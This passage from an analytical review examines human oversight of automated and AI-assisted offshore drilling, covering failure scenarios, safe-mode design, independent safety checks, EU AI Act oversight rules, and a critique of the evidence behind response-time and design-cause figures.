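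In a scenario analysis, the group takes a failure it can imagine and examines how people would handle it. The method is not meant to find hazards that a HAZOP overlooked. The handbook presents the checklists as a study of work as imagined and the scenarios as a study of work as done. The second description is overstated, because operators in a meeting room are only describing what they would do, and they already know that the valve is stuck. Their discussion is useful for finding missing information, but it gives poor estimates of how long a driller would take or how often one would choose wrongly.

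An analysis is useful only if the people who have to act on it see it. Johnsen and colleagues advise discussing the results with all the main parties, but KCA Deutag could not access NOV's analysis of the display its own drillers used.

### Three scenarios with artificial intelligence

Rodica Mihai and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute NORCE apply the same kind of reasoning to more advanced systems in *A technical perspective to human oversight in complex drilling automation systems* (2026). According to Havtil, the paper contains three "what if" scenarios.

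In one scenario, an autonomous system makes drilling decisions from uncertain data, and the driller does not understand those decisions well enough to intervene in time. This is plausible because NORCE has drilled 500 metres autonomously on a full-scale rig, according to DigiWells' *2025 friday show* (2025). In another scenario, artificial intelligence controls the well pressure while an operator supervises. The operator loses situation awareness because the display does not show clearly enough what the system bases its decisions on.

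In the remaining scenario, a planning tool built on a language model produces a plan with errors, and people who do not understand the tool's limitations use the plan wrongly. They may have days to find the mistake, but if the plan goes into the control system as data, later checks may use the same wrong values. Suppose the plan gives the fracture limit as 463 bar instead of 453. The controller would then accept 455 bar as safe, and a driller who compared the pressure with the plan would see nothing wrong.

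Mihai recommends tailoring information to people's roles. Those running the operation need to know how uncertain the data are and what the system is doing, while supervisors need to understand its limitations. Too much information would be counterproductive. Systems from different suppliers may also assess the same situation differently, so the rig needs a way to detect and flag these differences automatically.

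Like the invented valve failure, these scenarios show how an accident could happen but not how likely it is. The researchers also develop technical solutions to these problems, which may be why they discuss mostly technical remedies.

### Holding the well in a safe state

One of those solutions is Safe Mode Management. When the automation meets something it cannot handle, it moves the operation to a temporary safe state instead of shutting down abruptly or leaving everything to the operator. This gives the operator time to understand the situation before taking over. In drilling, the software might stop lowering the pipe, keep the pumps at a steady rate and hold the pressure at 447 bar. This addresses Bainbridge's concern that operators have to take over suddenly with little information.

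*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) proposes a similar approach for robots that fasten bolts. After a fault, the control program returns the robot to its last known safe state, and the operator can then repeat the step or switch to manual control. A well cannot return to an earlier state in this way, because fluid that has flowed in stays there until the crew removes it, and fractured rock stays fractured. The safe state therefore has to be one that the well can reach from its present condition.

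Sometimes no such state exists. Suppose that the system's estimate of the pressure may be wrong by up to *u* bar in either direction. It can be sure of staying between the two limits only if

2*u* < fracture pressure − fluid pressure

In the example well, the difference is 15 bar, so the estimate has to be accurate to within 7.5 bar. If a failing sensor makes the estimate uncertain by 10 bar, no setting is certain to be safe, and this is when the system would need to hand over control. There is also no safe pressure if one layer of rock lets fluid in at a pressure that fractures another.

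A safe state can also be temporary. The mud gels more firmly the longer the pumps are off, and pipe that stands still may stick to the wall of the well. If gas has entered the well, it rises, and in a closed well this increases the pressure below. Before drilling starts, a company should decide what the safe state is for each stage, how long it lasts and what the crew should do if no safe state exists. The driller also needs to see how much time is left before the state is no longer safe.

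Safe mode adds another mode to a cabin that may already have many. The minutes of a 2026 meeting of drilling engineers, published by the drilling contractors' association IADC (2026), list the need to tell the driller which system is in control and what it is doing. They also include the question of who has control if the people on the rig cannot manage the automation directly.

### What learning systems add

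Safe mode begins only if the system detects that something is wrong. Older automation can also fail to detect a problem, but detection is harder with learning systems. Havtil commissioned DNV to review the risks, and the resulting report is *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence*. In it, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may meet a situation it was not trained for without setting off any alarm. Somebody then has to notice from other information that its answer is wrong. They consider deep knowledge of the process more useful for this than knowledge of how the model works. But even an expert may miss a small error, and in a well with a narrow pressure window, that may be enough to take the pressure outside the window.

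The safest check therefore shares no software or data with the system it checks. Suppose a controller fails dangerously at one connection in 1,000, and a separate safety function misses one in 100 of those failures. Both then fail at about one connection in 100,000. If a tenth of the controller's failures come from a faulty sensor that the safety function also uses, both fail at about one connection in 9,200, or about eleven times as often. A driller who reads the same sensor is no more independent of the controller than the safety function is.

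Some models also give different answers to the same input, so passing a test once is weaker evidence than it is for conventional software. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 5% of runs, a tester needs to run the same case 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. This complicates technology qualification, which is still unfinished for some simpler systems.

Norwegian rules require safety functions to be separate from control functions and set much stricter standards for safety software. Markussen and colleagues therefore expect artificial intelligence to reach control functions first. They recommend that the industry seek ways to detect unsafe conditions automatically, because people are unreliable at it. DNV sells technology verification and so has an interest in more of it, but the argument for independent checks does not depend on who makes it. The review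 acknowledges that many of the difficulties also exist in complex software without artificial intelligence.

Companies have often neglected these risks. In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* (2025), the regulator's Elisabeth Lootz describes developers from other fields who know little about major accidents or offshore work. Companies often assess each system separately from the people and equipment around it. Many also rely on someone to step in if the system fails, despite research showing that people monitor automation poorly.

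Models may also become less accurate as conditions change. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), by three safety specialists at Equinor, adds that software which keeps learning may not keep the performance it had when it qualified. It therefore recommends that qualification continue throughout the software's life. A model frozen after training does not have this problem, but it can still become outdated when the rig gets a new pump.

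By the time of the interview, Havtil had received no reports of incidents involving artificial intelligence, but this is not very reassuring because the industry had no criteria for what to report.

### Whether oversight protects anyone

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in safeaipro's *AI human oversight*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These systems include autonomous drilling, according to NORCE's *Many potential usages for AI techniques from drilling*.

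Jan Tore Ludvigsen, who heads human factors at Equinor, supports the requirement but worries about how suppliers may use it. In Havtil's *AI on human terms*, he objects to technology companies claiming that a product is suitable for safety-critical work as long as a person monitors it. Such claims shift responsibility to the end user, who may be bored, trust the system too much and have lost the understanding needed to intervene. Ringstad and his co-authors likewise criticise approaches that treat people as the ultimate barrier and assume that oversight is possible. They also think the Act's concept of risk, which centres on threats to social and human values, fits major accidents poorly.

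The critics mainly object to a loose reading of the rule. Article 14 requires systems to be designed for effective oversight, and oversight that cannot work does not meet that requirement. If tests show that operators cannot catch the system's errors, a strict reading requires the developer to change the system, whereas a loose one lets the company add a screen and a person to watch it, who then gets the blame when something goes wrong.

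Equinor itself took the strict approach with an artificial intelligence assistant for control rooms. It tested the assistant with operators in a simulator, found its decisions too unreliable and dropped the project. The only account comes from the company and contains no figures, but it shows that testing with users can lead a company to drop a system before it reaches a control room.

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, prefer the term "meaningful human control", which came from the debate about autonomous weapons. They define it as the ability of a whole system, including its people and organisation, to be controlled by humans to avoid accidents, within the limits of what humans can do. In practice, people need the information, time, skill and authority to change what the system does. The driller in the valve scenario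 has the authority and perhaps the skill, but does not know why the sequence stopped. The definition sets no threshold, so a company and a regulator could disagree about whether control is meaningful.

Several proposals are meant to make the supervisor's task possible. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests limiting the speed or scope of a system's decisions to what people can supervise. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) recommends built-in limits that the system cannot override. *Drilling Contractor* reported in August 2026 that one speaker at a drilling industry panel expected people to make fewer individual decisions and to decide how cautious or aggressive the automation should be. This would give them some control in advance, when they have time to think.

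*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which covers artificial intelligence in general, accepts that people cannot approve every action and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is. This suits drilling, where only some steps are easy to undo. The paper also allows developers to relax approval once a system has proved reliable, which is riskier because most of the evidence of reliability will come from ordinary days.

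### The ten-minute claim

The time people need to respond is central to this dispute. Johnsen and Park state that it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis, and the 2025 edition of CRIOP includes a ten-minute reaction time in its definition of meaningful human control.

Their main source is an alarm guideline, EEMUA 191, which they cite as allowing six high-priority alarms an hour. That works out to ten minutes per alarm, but it is a limit on workload, not a measurement of how long operators take to respond in a crisis. An operator might deal with each alarm in two minutes and need the other eight for the rest of the job.

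Johnsen and Park also cite US Airways Flight 1549, which lost all engine power after hitting birds in 2009. The pilots took about two minutes to decide what to do and landed on the Hudson River. Johnsen and Park regard two minutes as an exceptional minimum, achieved by experienced pilots in a well-designed cockpit. Their remaining example, the one to three minutes that ships' radar plotting aids take to identify a problem, is a property of the equipment. By the end of the paper, they give the range as "10 minutes to 2 minutes" and argue that nobody should blame an operator who had less than three to ten minutes.

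Correct action can certainly take ten minutes. It took 22 minutes to connect the generators at Forsmark, and at Toledo nearly an hour was not enough because the operators lacked the information they needed. But correct action can also take less than ten minutes, and allowing operators ten minutes does not guarantee that they will act correctly.

Designers need to know what proportion of crews would respond correctly in the time available. Suppose that half of all crews respond correctly to a failure within four minutes and 95% within ten. If the design allows only the typical time of four minutes, half the crews would be too late to save the system. Allowing ten minutes is more sensible, but one crew in 20 would still be too late.

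Ten minutes is too long for many kicks, because 2,000 litres would enter the well in that time at the 200 litres a minute used earlier. If a failure leaves less time than most crews need, the automation should respond by itself or hold a safe state, as Bainbridge argued for failures that develop in seconds. The American F-16 fighter has a system that automatically pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Johnsen and Winge (2023), in *Human Factors and safety in automated and remote operations*, cite a study crediting it with preventing four crashes.

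### How design came to be blamed for half of all cases

Johnsen and Winge reviewed research on automation and remote operation to find out what causes accidents and whether better design could prevent them. Their searches found 80 papers from 2000 to 2022, and two researchers selected 25 as highly relevant. They then followed references to other work, interviewed specialists and read the regulator's reports. They write in the abstract that poor design is a root cause "in about 50% of the cases".

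The figure comes from two studies of accidents in general, so "the cases" are not specifically accidents with automated systems. Kinnersley and Roelen (2007) concluded that about half of the aviation and nuclear accidents they reviewed had root causes in design. Moura and colleagues (2016) found that design failure was the most frequent contributing factor in major accidents, at around 60%. A contributing factor is a weaker finding than a root cause, because one accident can have many contributing factors. In a third study in the review, of oil and gas leaks on Norwegian installations, 30 to 40% of the leaks were related to design.

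The number has since changed without new data. Johnsen and Park cite the same two general studies for a figure of 40 to 50%, and the CRIOP handbook cites them for 40 to 60%. Stig Ole Johnsen is an author of all three works, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Even if the 50% figure were firm, estimating how many accidents better design could prevent would require a comparison with systems that had no accident, which the review does not report. If half of those systems were equally badly designed, design would not explain why some systems had accidents and others did not. If only a fifth were, the odds of an accident would be four times as high with poor design.

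Johnsen and Winge did not find that automation had caused accidents in oil and gas, and attribute this to its limited use. They also cite a comparison in which automated well control reduced the risk of human failure by about 90%. A large reduction is to be expected when a system takes over most of the driller's tasks, because the driller has fewer chances to make mistakes. The percentage does not include software faults or designers' mistakes, and Johnsen and Winge want the system tested in operation.

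The 2025 review by Saghafian and colleagues looked for successful designs instead of accidents. It recommends starting with a written description of how people will use the system, connecting equipment from different suppliers through a common interface, making the automation predictable, and testing it with deliberate faults in a simulator. This advice is reasonable, but the support is thin because six of the review's eight groups of recommendations rely at least partly on the same 2013 conference paper.

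### Which remedies have the best support

Four remedies recur in the literature: fewer alarms, team training in simulators, user involvement and gradual introduction. The order below reflects the strength of the evidence that each one works, which may differ from how much it would help.

Reducing the number of alarms has the best support. Companies can count alarms before and after a change, and evidence from both Johan Sverdrup and Toledo indicates that operators struggle when there are too many. Nobody has measured how many accidents reducing alarms prevents. The difficulty is getting companies to make these reductions. Johnsen and Winge describe a review published in 2022 of alarm systems at 54 Norwegian installations, in which the regulator suggested improvements at all but one.

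Simulator training comes next. Laboratory research and the recovery at Forsmark support it, although the three-day course in Sætren's study did not prevent a serious error. The evidence is stronger for training in general than for team training. Training the driller, the pressure-control operator and the onshore specialists together is sensible because the valve scenario depends on all of them, but no study described here compares joint training with separate training.

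Involving users is a good way to find problems. Equinor studied drillers' cabins by interviewing drillers and visiting four rigs. Whitfield (2025), in *Equinor explores changes to driller's cabin design to boost performance*, reports that drillers had nine to twelve screens around them. Some screens blocked the view of the drill floor, and others stood in front of emergency buttons or the emergency exit. The team then designed three new cabin concepts but had tested them only virtually. In the drilling project that involved its users from early on, the evidence of success was likewise that people were satisfied with the result.

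The best evidence that involving users improves safety comes from supply ships. After a rise in collisions and injuries and one death in 2000, crews, managers and authorities formed a "Captains' Forum" to work on the causes. Johnsen and colleagues report large reductions in both. Some of the improvement might have come anyway, since the work began after an unusually bad period. The forum also dealt with ships already in service, so its results do not show that involving users in design has the same effect.

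Gradual introduction has the weakest direct evidence, although the reasoning for it is strong. Suppliers often let a system give advice before it controls anything, as JPT's *Drilling automation delivers more gas in less time* describes for a gas project off Argentina. This limits the damage from early faults and lets the crew compare the advice with their own judgement. SINTEF's 2020 study also concluded that automation had generally succeeded where companies introduced it step by step. But companies that proceed gradually may also be more careful in other ways, and nobody has compared them with similar companies that moved fast. Gradual introduction also works only if somebody evaluates each stage before the next begins, and Equinor did not do this with Novos.
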